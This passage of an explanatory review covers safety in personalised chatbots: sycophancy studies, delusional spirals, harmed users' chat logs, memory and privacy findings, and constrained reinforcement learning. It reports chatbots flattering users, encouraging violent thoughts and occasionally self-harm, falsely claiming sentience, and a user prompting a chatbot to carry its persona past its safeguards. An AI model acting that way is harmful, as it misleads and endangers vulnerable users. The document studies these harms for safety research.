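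Both groups talked to a chatbot or read its reply, so the results show that the choice between the two styles matters, but not how sycophantic advice compares with no AI advice. Some of the difference between the groups could come from the non-sycophantic chatbot making people more willing to apologise.

Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9% higher for quality in both experiments, and trusted the model more. The team did not train a model on these ratings, but a developer who used them as a reward would reinforce the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

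In the earlier example, where 2% of users were susceptible, the majority's ratings discouraged the system from manipulating everyone. Such ratings may protect less against flattery, because the average participant in these experiments preferred it. Its effects on judgement hardly changed when the team accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI. The experiments involved no profile or long-term memory, so a system would not need to identify susceptible users to gain from flattering people.

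### How agreement can build up over time

One flattering reply might make little difference to Ben, but he may act on it, report back and receive another. Some users have become convinced of extraordinary falsehoods over long conversations of this kind. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether good reasoning would protect users from this.

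The simulated user follows Bayes' rule exactly, raising or lowering each belief according to how well it predicts the evidence. Even this user could become dangerously confident in a false belief, and sycophancy helped to cause it. The result shows that such a spiral of growing confidence is possible under the model's assumptions, but it does not prove that real users spiral or estimate how often they do.

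A simpler example, with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that he has discovered an important formula, and he asks a chatbot about it. He assumes that an impartial chatbot would reply favourably 80% of the time if he were right and 40% if he were wrong. A favourable reply is therefore twice as likely if he is right, so each one doubles the odds he gives to being right.

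The odds start at 1 to 9, or 10%. Each favourable reply doubles them, to 2 to 9 (18%) after one reply and 4 to 9 (31%) after two. After five, he is 78% sure. His arithmetic is correct, but he has misjudged the chatbot, which replies favourably to every idea. Its replies therefore carry no information, and his confidence should have stayed at 10%.

Warning him about sycophancy would help, but how much depends on what he then assumes. The table gives his confidence under three assumptions.

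| Favourable replies | The chatbot is impartial | Half of its replies are flattery | It is either impartial or always flatters, with even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 18% | 13% | 13% |
| 3 | 47% | 19% | 14% |
| 5 | 78% | 28% | 13% |
| 10 | 99% | 58% | 11% |

If the user assumes that half of the chatbot's replies are flattery, he expects a favourable reply 90% of the time if he is right and 70% if he is wrong. Each favourable reply still multiplies the odds that he is right by 9/7, so enough of them will convince him. If he thinks the chatbot may flatter every time, a long run of favourable replies makes him suspect that it does, and his confidence falls back towards 10%. A chatbot that occasionally disagreed could keep him from suspecting this.

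Chandra and colleagues found that the spiral persisted when they told the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic, and also when the chatbot could not invent false claims. A chatbot limited to true facts can still mislead by selecting which ones to mention. If 40% of the facts about a worthless formula sound favourable, a chatbot that looks at five random facts will find at least one favourable fact 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵). If it mentions only that one, everything it says is true, but a user who takes the fact as typical will still become more confident in the formula.

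The mechanism requires neither reinforcement learning nor memory. The chatbot needs only the idea the man has just put forward. Training on approval could make the chatbot more likely to agree, and memory could carry his mistaken belief into the next conversation, where the chatbot might treat it as established.

### Records of conversations that ended in harm

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied the chat histories of 19 people whose chatbot use had reportedly caused them psychological harm. The histories contained 391,562 messages, an average of over 20,000 per person. The researchers read samples, developed 28 categories of behaviour and used an LLM to apply them to every message.

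The main findings were:

- Users showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages.
- More than 80% of the chatbots' messages contained signs of sycophancy.
- Chatbots presented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.
- When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbot encouraged them in a third of cases.
- When users disclosed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot often acknowledged their feelings, but in a small number of cases it encouraged self-harm.

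Many of Moore and colleagues' participants came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and some had already appeared in news reports. The researchers also excluded chat histories that showed no sign of delusion. Their percentages therefore don't apply to chatbot users in general, and cannot be used to estimate how common delusional spirals are or how many people have similar conversations without coming to harm.

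There was also no comparison group. Sycophancy may be almost as frequent in ordinary conversations, in which case finding it in 80% of messages would not explain why these users became deluded. The user's beliefs could also prompt the chatbot to agree, while its agreement strengthens those beliefs.

The labels also contain some error. On a sample of 560 messages, the LLM's agreement with the researchers was 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers agreed with one another only slightly more, at 0.61, so some of these behaviours are hard even for people to identify.

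In one case, a user maintained a kind of memory for a chatbot. The user asked the chatbot for a text that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards, then pasted the text into several conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot claimed that the text had given rise to a form of consciousness. This process produced a lasting personalised character without changing the model's weights.

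It is usually impossible to tell from a transcript whether a reply resulted from reinforcement learning, stored memory or the preceding conversation. The logs are therefore better evidence of what happened to these 19 people than of which part of the technology caused it.

### Attachment, dependence and benefits

In the same logs, messages that expressed romantic interest or friendship tended to come before much longer stretches of conversation. They also tended to occur near messages in which the chatbot claimed to be sentient or a person. Moore and colleagues suggest that such messages could encourage excessive use or result from it.

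The direction of causation matters for systems trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for long conversations, such as those built by Chai Research and by Peng and colleagues. If a chatbot's declarations of affection keep people talking, this training could make the declarations more frequent. If people instead become affectionate after talking for a long time, the training would be less likely to have that effect. An experiment that varied the chatbot's declarations at random could distinguish these possibilities, but it could harm vulnerable participants.

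Dependence is harder to measure than conversation length. A person who talks to a chatbot every evening may depend on it, or may just find it useful. Signs of dependence would include using it more than one wants to, giving up other relationships for it, or being unable to make decisions without it. Cheng and colleagues measured none of these directly. In their experiments, people who had received sycophantic advice said they were more likely to use the model again for similar questions. This is a reason to expect more use, but an intention stated after one session is not evidence of a lasting habit.

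Many people could experience such effects, good or bad. Surveys cited by Moore and colleagues found that 16% of US adults had used AI for social companionship and 24% had used chatbots for mental health. In another survey, 52% of US teenagers said they regularly used AI for companionship. These figures don't show how many users benefit or become dependent.

The best evidence of benefit that they cite is a randomised trial of a generative AI chatbot in US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Those who used it had significantly larger reductions in symptoms than those on a waiting list. This does not show that the chatbot would match a therapist. The trial also tested treatment for particular conditions, so its result may not apply to a companion whose developer rewards it for keeping people in conversation.

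Other studies cited in the same paper found that people struggled to tell chatbots' replies from therapists' and rated the chatbots' replies as more empathetic. These ratings are weaker evidence of benefit than a reduction in symptoms, because a reply can seem more caring or helpful without doing the person more good. Cheng and colleagues' participants, for example, gave higher ratings to the advice that left them less willing to repair a relationship.

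The trial measured symptoms, the logs recorded long-term use, and the advice experiments compared two styles of reply. To tell support from dependence, a study would have to do all three, by randomly assigning people to different versions of a companion and tracking their symptoms, relationships and use for months. It could also give some participants a version with memory and others a version trained on users' approval, to find out which feature causes any harm.

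## Errors about the user: exploration, wrong profiles and private data

A dialogue system with no incentive to flatter or manipulate people can still harm them. Even with a perfect reward, the bank's assistant could advise Ben badly because it had not yet learned which replies help people like him, or because its profile of him was wrong.

### Exploration on real people

A system that learns by trial and error must send replies to users to learn their effects. Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2017) warned in *Ethical Challenges in Data-Driven Dialogue Systems* that exploring in a live setting could be fatal in sensitive uses such as medical advice, mental health support and conversation with drivers.

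Even a low rate of exploration affects many users. If the bank's assistant takes a random action on 2% of its turns, about 18% of ten-turn conversations will contain at least one random action (1 − 0.98¹⁰). An LLM usually explores less drastically, by sampling among replies that are already fairly likely, but some of those can also be harmful.

Personalisation requires more exploration, because a reply that worked for one customer may not work for another. If one customer in a thousand has a gambling problem, it would take about 100,000 conversations to include 100 such customers, and those 100 would receive the assistant's early mistakes.

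Tests before release cannot rule out harm if the policy keeps changing. Suppose testers read 1,000 conversations and find no harmful ones. They can then be 95% confident that the policy they tested causes harm in fewer than about 0.3% of similar conversations. If the system learns from its users the next day, its policy changes and the result no longer applies. Henderson and colleagues point out that developers may be unable to validate a system's performance offline if it learns in real time.

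A developer can avoid the problem by training in batches and testing each fixed version before release, so that the tests apply to the policy that is released. The tests still cover only what somebody thought to measure, and OpenAI's required tests did not measure sycophancy before the GPT-4o update. Jain and colleagues found that a fixed model can also behave differently once it has a memory of its user, and no tester can try it with every user's memory.

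Henderson and colleagues suggest making exploration safer by proving limits on what the system will try or by restricting the actions available to it. NJFun's designers restricted its options so that any sequence of them would make sense to a caller. An LLM can write almost anything, so its developers cannot check every option.

Henderson and colleagues think absolute safety guarantees are probably impossible, and propose a conditional one. A developer would train a model to recognise unsafe replies, then put an upper limit on the probability that the dialogue system produces a reply this model would flag. The guarantee doesn't cover unsafe replies that the model misses. If the model is given the reply but no information about the user, it will miss replies that are dangerous only for certain people.

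### The same reply to two different people

*Personalized Safety in LLMs* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces PENGUIN, a benchmark that measures how well models handle differences in users' circumstances. One of its questions is "Should I leave my partner of 5 years even though I still love them?" Advising the user to trust their feelings may do little harm if they have savings and close friends, but it could be dangerous if they feel hopeless and have a history of self-harm.

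PENGUIN has 14,000 scenarios, divided equally among seven areas of life, including health, money and relationships. Each scenario combines a question with a profile of the person asking it. The profile has ten fields: age, gender, marital status, profession, finances, education, physical health, mental health, history of self-harm and current emotion.

Half of the scenarios come from Reddit. The team collected posts from communities where people discuss serious problems and used GPT-4o to extract the ten profile fields. They kept only the 0.4% of posts that filled at least seven fields. For the other half, they started with about 700 situations, such as deciding whether to tell family about a cancer diagnosis. They matched these with plausible profiles and had GPT-4o write ten questions that each person might ask.

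Each model answered every question twice, once with the user's profile and once without it. GPT-4o rated each reply from 1 to 5 for sensitivity to risk, empathy and fit to the user's situation, and the safety score was the average of the three ratings. GPT-4o always saw the full profile, so it could penalise a reply that looked harmless but was wrong for that person. All six models scored higher with the profile, and their average score rose from 2.79 to 4.00.

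The strongest safety argument for personalisation is that a system that knows nothing about its users has to give vulnerable and secure users the same reply to the same message, so it either endangers some people or treats everyone as vulnerable. General safety training cannot fully solve this problem, because it teaches a model to avoid replies that would be harmful whoever received them, and many replies that endanger vulnerable users are harmless to others.

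The size of the improvement, a 43% increase in the score, is harder to interpret and does not mean 43% less harm. One of the three ratings measured how well the reply fit the user's situation, so it was almost bound to rise once the model knew that situation. Another measured empathy, which is different from safety. No real person acted on the advice. GPT-4o, which gave the scores, also helped to write the scenarios and was one of the six models, though its scores correlated closely with people's on a sample of 350 cases (0.92).

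Later benchmarks apply the idea to other settings. *CASTLE* (2026) covers students, including the risk that they come to depend on the model for learning. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) covers models that read images.

### Deciding what to ask

Real users seldom have complete profiles, so Wu and colleagues also tested which fields matter most by giving models one field at a time in 1,000 scenarios. Current emotion and mental health raised the score most, and history of self-harm was also in the top three.

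The most useful fields seemed to vary from person to person. The team tried all 120 possible sets of three fields in 50 scenarios, and the best set for each person scored higher than the set of emotion, mental health and self-harm history. This comparison favours the best set, because the highest of 120 noisy scores will tend to be high even if the sets are equally useful.

Wu and colleagues then built an agent called RAISE, which asks the user for this information. For a question q, its task is to choose a set of fields U that gives

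the highest Safety(q, U), with no more than B fields in U

where B is the largest number of questions it may ask. It plans the order of its questions in advance with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that simulates many sequences of choices and spends more time on the promising ones. At each step, the search picks the field a with the highest value of

Q(U with a added) + c · p(a) · √N / (1 + Nₐ)

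Q is the average safety score the search has found so far with that field included. The second term encourages exploration. It is larger when p(a), an LLM's prediction of the field's importance, is high and when the search has rarely tried the field. Nₐ is the number of times the search has tried field a, N is the total for all the remaining fields, and c sets the weight given to exploration. This exploration happens offline, so no user receives its bad trials.

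When a user asks a new question, RAISE looks up similar questions and uses their stored plans as a guide. After each answer from the user, an LLM judges whether there is enough information to reply safely. If there isn't, RAISE asks for the next field. The table gives average results for the six models.

| Version | Safety score | Questions per user |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the user | 2.86 | 0 |
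| Asks until it judges that it knows enough | 3.56 | 2.5 |
| Also plans the order of its questions | 3.77 | 2.7 |

Most of the gain came from asking at all. Planning added 0.21 points on average, and only 0.01 for one of the smaller models.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed every field was equally easy to obtain, so their test treats a question about self-harm the same as a question about age. A real customer who wanted a car loan might refuse to answer the self-harm question, lie or leave.

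### Outdated and borrowed facts

The profiles in PENGUIN match the people whom the judge has in mind. Profiles in commercial products may not. Hindustan Times' *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn’t Always a Good Thing* describes several ways in which they go wrong:

- A parent asks about a child's symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Weeks later, the chatbot adapts its productivity advice to attention problems that it attributes to the parent.
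- Two people share an account, and one receives advice based on the other's job search.
- A user who was training for a marathon tears a knee ligament but never mentions it, and continues to receive meal and fitness plans for a very active person.

Similarly, if the bank's assistant once helped Ben's brother on Ben's account, it might assume that Ben has borrowed before and show him only a short answer, without the explanation he needs.

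A correct fact can also cause problems when a chatbot uses it where it isn't relevant. The article quotes Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer who told a chatbot about his separation so that it would leave his wife out of a travel plan. The chatbot then connected his busy schedule and a frustrating day at work to the divorce.

### Measuring over-personalisation

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls this over-personalisation and divides it into three types. The system may bring in personal facts unrelated to the question, be sycophantic, or give nearly the same answer to different questions because it keeps returning to the same facts. The benchmark has 1,700 questions about 20 speakers from a collection of long conversations.

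They tested six LLMs, each without memory and with four memory systems. Adding memory lowered the overall score by 26% to 61%. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini, with higher scores being better. The last column comes from a separate test of how well the system answered questions about past conversations.

| Memory system | Leaves out irrelevant personal facts | Resists false claims of fact | Overall | Recall |
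|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 81.0 | 83.1 | – |
| Simple retrieval | 77.6 | 38.6 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 37.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 39.2 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

A model without memory has no personal facts to misuse, so its near-perfect score in the first column is unsurprising. Adding memory also roughly halved the model's score for resisting false claims about subjects connected with the user's profile, which is a more informative result.

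MEMOS had the best recall but misused personal facts more often than simple retrieval did. A developer who tested only recall would choose MEMOS. Mem0 did badly on both measures, so over-personalisation does not always come with good recall.

Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems usually retrieved something even when no stored memory was relevant. The models then gave the retrieved text more than twice as much attention as the question, after adjusting for length. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input, and is only indirect evidence of what caused a reply. Filtering or compressing the memories helped somewhat, but often made useful personalisation worse.

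### What ChatGPT stored about its users

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, ACM Web Conference 2026) examined what ChatGPT had stored about 80 regular users. The participants obtained their chat histories through their right of access under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and donated them to the researchers. The data contained 2,050 memories belonging to 65 of the participants.

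The researchers searched the message before each memory for requests such as "remember" or "save". They found one in only 4% of cases, so ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. The search terms they list are English, although 60% of participants lived in Germany, Italy, France or Spain, so the search may have missed some requests. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, searched in several languages, allowed for misspellings and got almost the same result.

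| Measure | Dash's participants, mostly in Europe and the US | Zaman and Hoque's, in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the sample | 80 | 1,057 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 7,051 |
| Created without a detected request | 96% | 95% |
| Main finding on content | 28% personal data, 52% psychological details | 41% health disclosures |

The figures on what the memories contained depend on broad categories. Of the memories that Dash and colleagues classed as psychological, 73% recorded a desire, which could be an ordinary preference or goal. Only 14% of them, about 7% of all memories, recorded an emotion. Some were still very private, such as a note that a user feared failure when making major career decisions. About 7% of all memories fell into the GDPR's special categories, most often health, although OpenAI's policy was not to store sensitive information unless the user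 asked. GPT-4o classified the memories, and it agreed with human annotators on personal data only 74% of the time.

Zaman and Hoque's figure of 41% of memories covers an even broader range of disclosures. In 62% of those memories, the main disclosure was a detail such as age, gender or occupation, and in another 17% it was a lifestyle habit such as diet. The rest, about 8% of all memories, include symptoms, stigmatised conditions and the names of clinics.

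Zaman and Hoque argue that memory records temporary complaints as lasting traits. One memory entry, with identifying details changed, recorded that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough", with no indication of when this might stop being true. Their totals give less support to their claim that memory disproportionately retains the most dangerous information, because high or extreme privacy risks appeared in 3.6% of both conversations and memories.

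Most memories reflected what users had written. GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories in Dash and colleagues' data as restating something from the user's history, 14% as following logically from it, and 9% as having weak support or none. For example, one user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT stored that the user liked Nirvana. GPT-4o had no access to uploaded files, so some of the memories it classified as unsupported may have been correct. However, a memory can match the conversation and still be false. If a mother describes her son's symptoms without mentioning him, an accurate summary of her words will attribute the symptoms to her.

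ChatGPT's memory has changed since these participants' data was collected. Both studies counted individual entries that ChatGPT saved during a conversation. OpenAI's *Dreaming* (2026) acknowledges that such entries tend to become outdated and eventually incorrect. It introduces a system that combines information from many conversations in the background and revises it over time, for example by changing a planned trip to a past one. Users can read and correct a summary of what the system has learned. They can also see which information shaped an answer and delete that information, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*.

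These controls would help with the mother's symptoms, provided she checks them. The new system, which the 96% figure does not cover, depends even less on users asking it to remember things. OpenAI evaluates it on recalling useful facts, following preferences and staying up to date. None of these criteria directly tests whether the model leaves out a correct but irrelevant fact without being told to.

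Deleting a memory also does not remove information from a model's weights. Henderson and colleagues trained a small dialogue model on 10,000 exchanges plus ten that contained invented secrets. When they entered the text that had preceded a secret in training, the model produced the secret with nearly 100% accuracy, although secrets that used words from the ordinary exchanges were harder to extract. The test shows why training shared weights on private conversations can expose one user's information to another, but not how often a modern LLM would do this.

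### Protection that depends on private information

The most useful fields in PENGUIN were emotion, mental health and self-harm history, which are also among the most private. Henderson and colleagues wanted dialogue systems to recognise vulnerable users and monitor their condition. OpenAI's policy against storing health information unless asked would prevent some of that monitoring. Protecting users may therefore require a system to infer that they are vulnerable, but respect for their privacy is a reason not to make or keep that inference.

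Dash and colleagues propose a privacy tool that rewrites questions so that they reveal less about the user. Over 94% of its rewrites prevented the system from linking sensitive information to the person. In one example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes a request for strategies for quitting cannabis. This is more private, but it no longer shows that the user is struggling.

*PSG-Agent* (2025) describes a safety filter that needs the data the privacy tool is designed to hide. The filter extracts a profile from the user's chat history, gives each request a risk score from 0 to 100, and uses the score to allow, limit or refuse the request. A system trained on approval could use the same profile to find people it can manipulate, as the model did in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

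Inferences about vulnerability will also often be wrong. As a hypothetical example, suppose 2% of users are at serious risk, and a classifier flags 90% of them and 5% of everyone else. It would flag 6.7% of all users, but only 27% of those flagged would be at risk. If the system stores the label, the other 73% may receive overcautious answers for months without knowing why.

Storing less would limit this damage. RAISE needs the user's answers only for its next reply, so a developer could delete them afterwards. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US campaign group, has drafted legislation that would wipe chatbots' memory between sessions with teenagers, so that the chatbots don't build on harmful states of mind. But if a teenager mentioned suicide last week, this would also erase what could be the most important information for the chatbot to have today.

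For some risks, a system can protect people without classifying them. The bank's assistant could show every customer the monthly repayments and check that they can afford them before it recommends a loan. This would protect Ben without labelling him as vulnerable, and would take Ana about a minute. The approach works less well for suicidal thoughts, because asking everybody about them would be intrusive and the safest reply depends on the answer.

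## Limits on expected harm: constrained reinforcement learning

Checking that every customer can afford the repayments deals with one known risk. Constrained reinforcement learning is more general. It measures harm separately from reward, as a cost, and searches for the policy with the highest reward among those that keep the expected cost within a chosen limit.

### Reward subject to a limit

The usual model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), which adds a cost c for each action and a limit d to an ordinary decision process. The problem is to find the policy that

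maximises J_R = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

subject to J_C = E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over all conversations the policy might have. If a harmful conversation has a total cost of 1, any other has a total cost of 0, and costs are not discounted, J_C is the probability that a conversation is harmful.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the bank's assistant can choose between two strategies and that the bank sets a limit of 0.04.

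| Strategy | Average reward | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Warm and engaging | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Plain | 0.6 | 0.01 |

The engaging strategy exceeds the limit, while the plain one stays below it. If the assistant uses the engaging strategy in a fraction p of its conversations and the plain one in the rest, the probability of harm is 0.01 + 0.09p. This reaches the limit of 0.04 when p is one third, and the average reward is then 0.6 + 0.4/3 = 0.733.

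*Reinforcement learning for dialogue systems optimization with user adaptation* (Carrara, 2019) cites a 1985 theorem by Beutler and Ross, under which the best policy in a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is a random mixture of two deterministic policies. An ordinary MDP never requires a random choice.

A limit on average harm still permits the engaging strategy, which harms one in ten customers. The assistant uses this strategy in a randomly chosen third of its conversations, and these account for five sixths of all the harm. Ben's conversation could be one of these. A bank that would never knowingly take a 10% risk with a customer has to forbid the strategy outright.

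### The Lagrangian and its multiplier

Most methods for solving a CMDP combine the reward and the limit in a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Here π is the policy, and the multiplier λ is the penalty for each unit of cost above the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive and L falls without bound as λ grows. If it stays within the limit, the bracket is zero or negative, so L is smallest at λ = 0, where it equals the reward. The policy with the highest minimum of L over λ therefore solves the original problem.

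Training reverses the order by improving the policy for the current λ, then adjusting λ. While λ is fixed, the term λd is a constant, so the first step is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. In theory, the reversal gives the same answer if policies can be random and at least one of them stays strictly below the limit, but this is not guaranteed when training with neural networks.

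At the right multiplier, the bank's two strategies are equally good:

1.0 − 0.10λ = 0.6 − 0.01λ, so λ = 0.4/0.09 = 4.44

This is also the rate at which the average reward increases as the limit is raised, so raising the limit from 0.04 to 0.05 would add about 0.044.

Nobody knows this value in advance, so the training procedure finds it with a simple rule, in which η is a step size:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(measured cost − d))

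Suppose that η is 10, λ starts at 0, and each round of training finds the best strategy for the current λ. At first, the engaging strategy is best. Its cost exceeds the limit by 0.06, so λ rises by 0.6 a round and reaches 4.8 after eight rounds. The plain strategy is then best. Its cost is 0.03 below the limit, so λ falls to 4.5 and then 4.2, where the engaging strategy is best again. Training then alternates between one engaging round and two plain ones, which gives the right mixture on average. But a developer who saves the policy from a single round could get one that is always engaging and has a harm rate of 0.10. Real training changes the policy more gradually, so the swings are usually smoother.

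With a fixed weight on harm instead of a limit, the best policy is to always be engaging if the weight is below 4.44, which gives a harm rate of 0.10, and to always be plain if it is above 4.44, which gives a harm rate of 0.01. At exactly 4.44, these two policies and every mixture of them score the same.

The break-even weight also changes with the rewards. If a redesign raised the engaging strategy's reward to 1.5, the break-even weight would rise to 0.9/0.09 = 10. Under a fixed weight of 5, the assistant would then switch from the plain strategy to the engaging one, and harm would increase tenfold. With a limit on harm, the multiplier would rise until the harm rate returned to 0.04. Meta gave its helpfulness, safety and heart rewards fixed weights, so nothing in its objective capped safety violations.

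### A risk budget as an input

The limit in a CMDP stays fixed once training begins, so a developer who wants a stricter policy has to train again. In Carrara's thesis, the policy instead receives the limit as an input, called a budget. The same trained policy can then be more cautious with some customers than with others.

At each turn, the policy chooses an action and the budget for the next turn. It estimates two Q-values for every combination of action and budget, one for future reward and one for future cost. Each combination can be plotted as a point on a graph, with cost along the bottom and reward up the side. The best choices lie on the upper edge of the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. The policy finds the two corners of this edge on either side of its current budget and chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the expected cost equal the budget.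 In the bank example, the corners have costs of 0.01 and 0.10. The budget of 0.04 is a third of the way between them, so the policy chooses the second corner with probability 1/3.

Carrara tested the method on a simulated telephone service that had to collect three facts within ten turns. The system could ask callers to speak, in which case it misunderstood 60% of their answers, or to use the keypad, which produced no errors but carried a 25% risk that they would hang up. It received a reward for getting all three facts right and a cost if the caller hung up.

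*Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (Carrara, Laroche and colleagues, 2019) compared a single budgeted policy with a standard one trained ten times with different multipliers. The budgeted policy did almost as well and kept to its budgets in the dialogue task. The usual proof that repeated updates of Q converge does not apply to this method, although the updates did converge in the experiments.

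Two sample dialogues, both unsuccessful, show how the budget affects the system's behaviour. With a budget of 0, the system never requested keypad input and kept asking for the same fact aloud until it ran out of turns. With a budget of 0.5, it first asked aloud, then requested keypad input for the facts that were still uncertain. The caller hung up at the third keypad request.

The constraint in this experiment limited how often callers hung up, which isn't the same as limiting harm to them. A customer who hangs up on a pushy assistant may be better off, and a limit on hang-ups could train a system to keep people on the line. Carrara also points out that the policy must set the next budget before the user responds. The budget would therefore be the same whether Ben reacted with relief or distress.

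*Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) also adds the remaining budget to the state. In its version, a system can reach a point where every available action is expected to exceed that budget. A dialogue system would need a fallback for this case, such as handing the customer to a member of staff.

### Cautious starts with new users

Carrara wanted adjustable caution because a system knows least about a user in their first conversations. A mistake then could drive the user away for good, and the system would lose the data it needed to adapt. The thesis therefore proposes a cautious policy, shared by all users, for these early conversations. For example, a system might greet new callers politely but get straight to the point with regular ones.

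The proposed method, ε-safe, chooses each action using one of three policies, picked at random: the best one it has learned for this user, an exploratory one, or the cautious one. Carrara tested it on ten simulated users, who differed in how likely they were to hang up when asked to use the keypad. One version used a hand-written cautious policy that repeated unclear questions aloud, and the other used a riskier policy that asked for keypad input instead. Over 1,000 dialogues, the policies learned with the two versions had slightly different success rates but the same overall score.

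Carrara concluded that the cautious start had no significant advantage, and suspected that the simulated hang-ups were too simple. The comparison measured only the policy each system eventually learned, and did not report how many users hung up in the early conversations, where caution should help most. The experiment also did not use the budgeted policies, so nobody in this line of work has yet shown that a risk budget protects new users.

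### Safe RLHF

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) applied a cost limit to the training of LLMs. In ordinary RLHF, annotators have to decide whether a helpful but dangerous reply is better than a safe refusal. Annotators for *Safe RLHF* instead ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately, and labelled a reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. They agreed with one another on 69% of helpfulness comparisons and 67% of safety comparisons, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

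The team trained a reward model on the first set of rankings and a cost model on the second. The cost model also learned from the safety labels, so that harmful replies should score above zero and harmless ones below it.

Dai and colleagues wanted every reply to every prompt to have a cost of at most zero. Reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee this, so they limited the average cost instead. This requirement is much weaker because the costs are scores rather than probabilities, and negative scores can offset positive ones. If one reply has a cost of +3 and three others have a cost of −1 each, the average is zero even though a quarter of the replies are harmful.

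Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model based on the first version of Llama, over three rounds and updated the multiplier from the average cost. Annotators judged 53% of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.5% after the third round. The team designed many of the test prompts to provoke harm, so these figures don't estimate harm in ordinary use. They also tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved either helpfulness or safety but worsened the other, and even the moderate ones, 1 and 2, did worse than the adjustable multiplier when GPT-4 judged the replies.

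The experiment covered only single replies to single prompts, so it could not measure harm that builds up over a conversation. The cost model had no information about the user, so a reply had the same cost whether it went to Ana or to Ben.

### Later methods for language models

In Safe RLHF, the measured average can fall below the limit by luck. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test before release. They set aside some of the prompts, train the model on the rest with a deliberately pessimistic limit, and then calculate an upper bound on its average cost from the prompts they set aside:

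upper bound = average cost + t × s/√m

Here s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test replies, and t comes from Student's t distribution at the chosen confidence level. If the bound is above the limit, the procedure returns "No Solution Found" and the developer can keep the old model.

Suppose the limit is zero and a model's test replies have an average cost of −0.05, with a standard deviation of 1. With 1,000 replies, the upper bound at 95% confidence is about +0.002, so the model fails. With 4,000 replies and the same average, the bound is about −0.024, so the model passes.

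Chittepu and colleagues prove that the chance of their method releasing a model that breaks the limit is no higher than the developer has specified. They tested the method on three models with up to 3 billion parameters. The guarantee applies to the average score from their cost model on prompts like those in the test. They trained the cost model on comparisons alone, without Safe RLHF's safety labels. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so a score of zero no longer necessarily marks the border between harmless and harmful replies.

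Other successors change how training enforces the limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Safe RLHF to models that also take images as input, and keeps the multiplier positive by adjusting its logarithm. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty. In general, a fixed penalty can enforce a limit if it is large enough and applies only to the cost above the limit. In the bank example, any penalty above 4.44 on the excess would produce the right mixture.

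*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the model's weights unchanged and sets the trade-off between reward and cost while the model generates its reply. As with Carrara's budgets, changing the trade-off does not require retraining.

*Towards Emotionally Intelligent and Responsible Reinforcement Learning* (Keerthana and Gupta, 2025) comes closest to personalised dialogue. It proposes a CMDP for systems that support people with depression, addiction or other mental health problems. The state contains the user's attributes, engagement history and estimated emotional condition. The reward combines engagement with emotional fit, and the cost measures ethical or emotional violations, such as an insensitive recommendation to somebody in distress.

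The paper is a proposal and reports no results. It outlines a simulation with several baselines, and its conclusion refers to experiments, but it describes none that were run. It refers to "hard safety limits", but its formula limits only the expected cost. The method would also need accurate estimates of emotion, because the cost of a recommendation depends on the user's state. If the system mistook Ben's anxiety for enthusiasm, it could press him to borrow more without recording a violation.

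### Who bears the average harm

A more basic weakness of an average limit in personalised systems is that it allows harm to be concentrated on a few users. If the limit on the probability of harm is 0.02, a policy that harms the susceptible 2% of users every time, and nobody else, still meets it.

The Lagrangian can favour this outcome because it penalises harm to every user equally, so the best policy causes harm wherever this brings the most extra reward. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, that would be among the users who rated harmful encouragement highly. Lowering the limit to 0.01 would halve the total harm, but these susceptible users could still suffer all the remaining harm.

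One remedy is to apply a separate limit to each group:

E[cost | user belongs to group g] ≤ d, for every group g

Each group then has its own multiplier, which rises when that group suffers too much harm. The developer has to know who belongs to which group and needs enough conversations from each. To be 95% confident that a group's harm rate is below 0.02, a tester needs about 150 conversations from that group, none of them harmful. If the group makes up 2% of users, a random sample needs about 7,500 conversations to include that many from the group.

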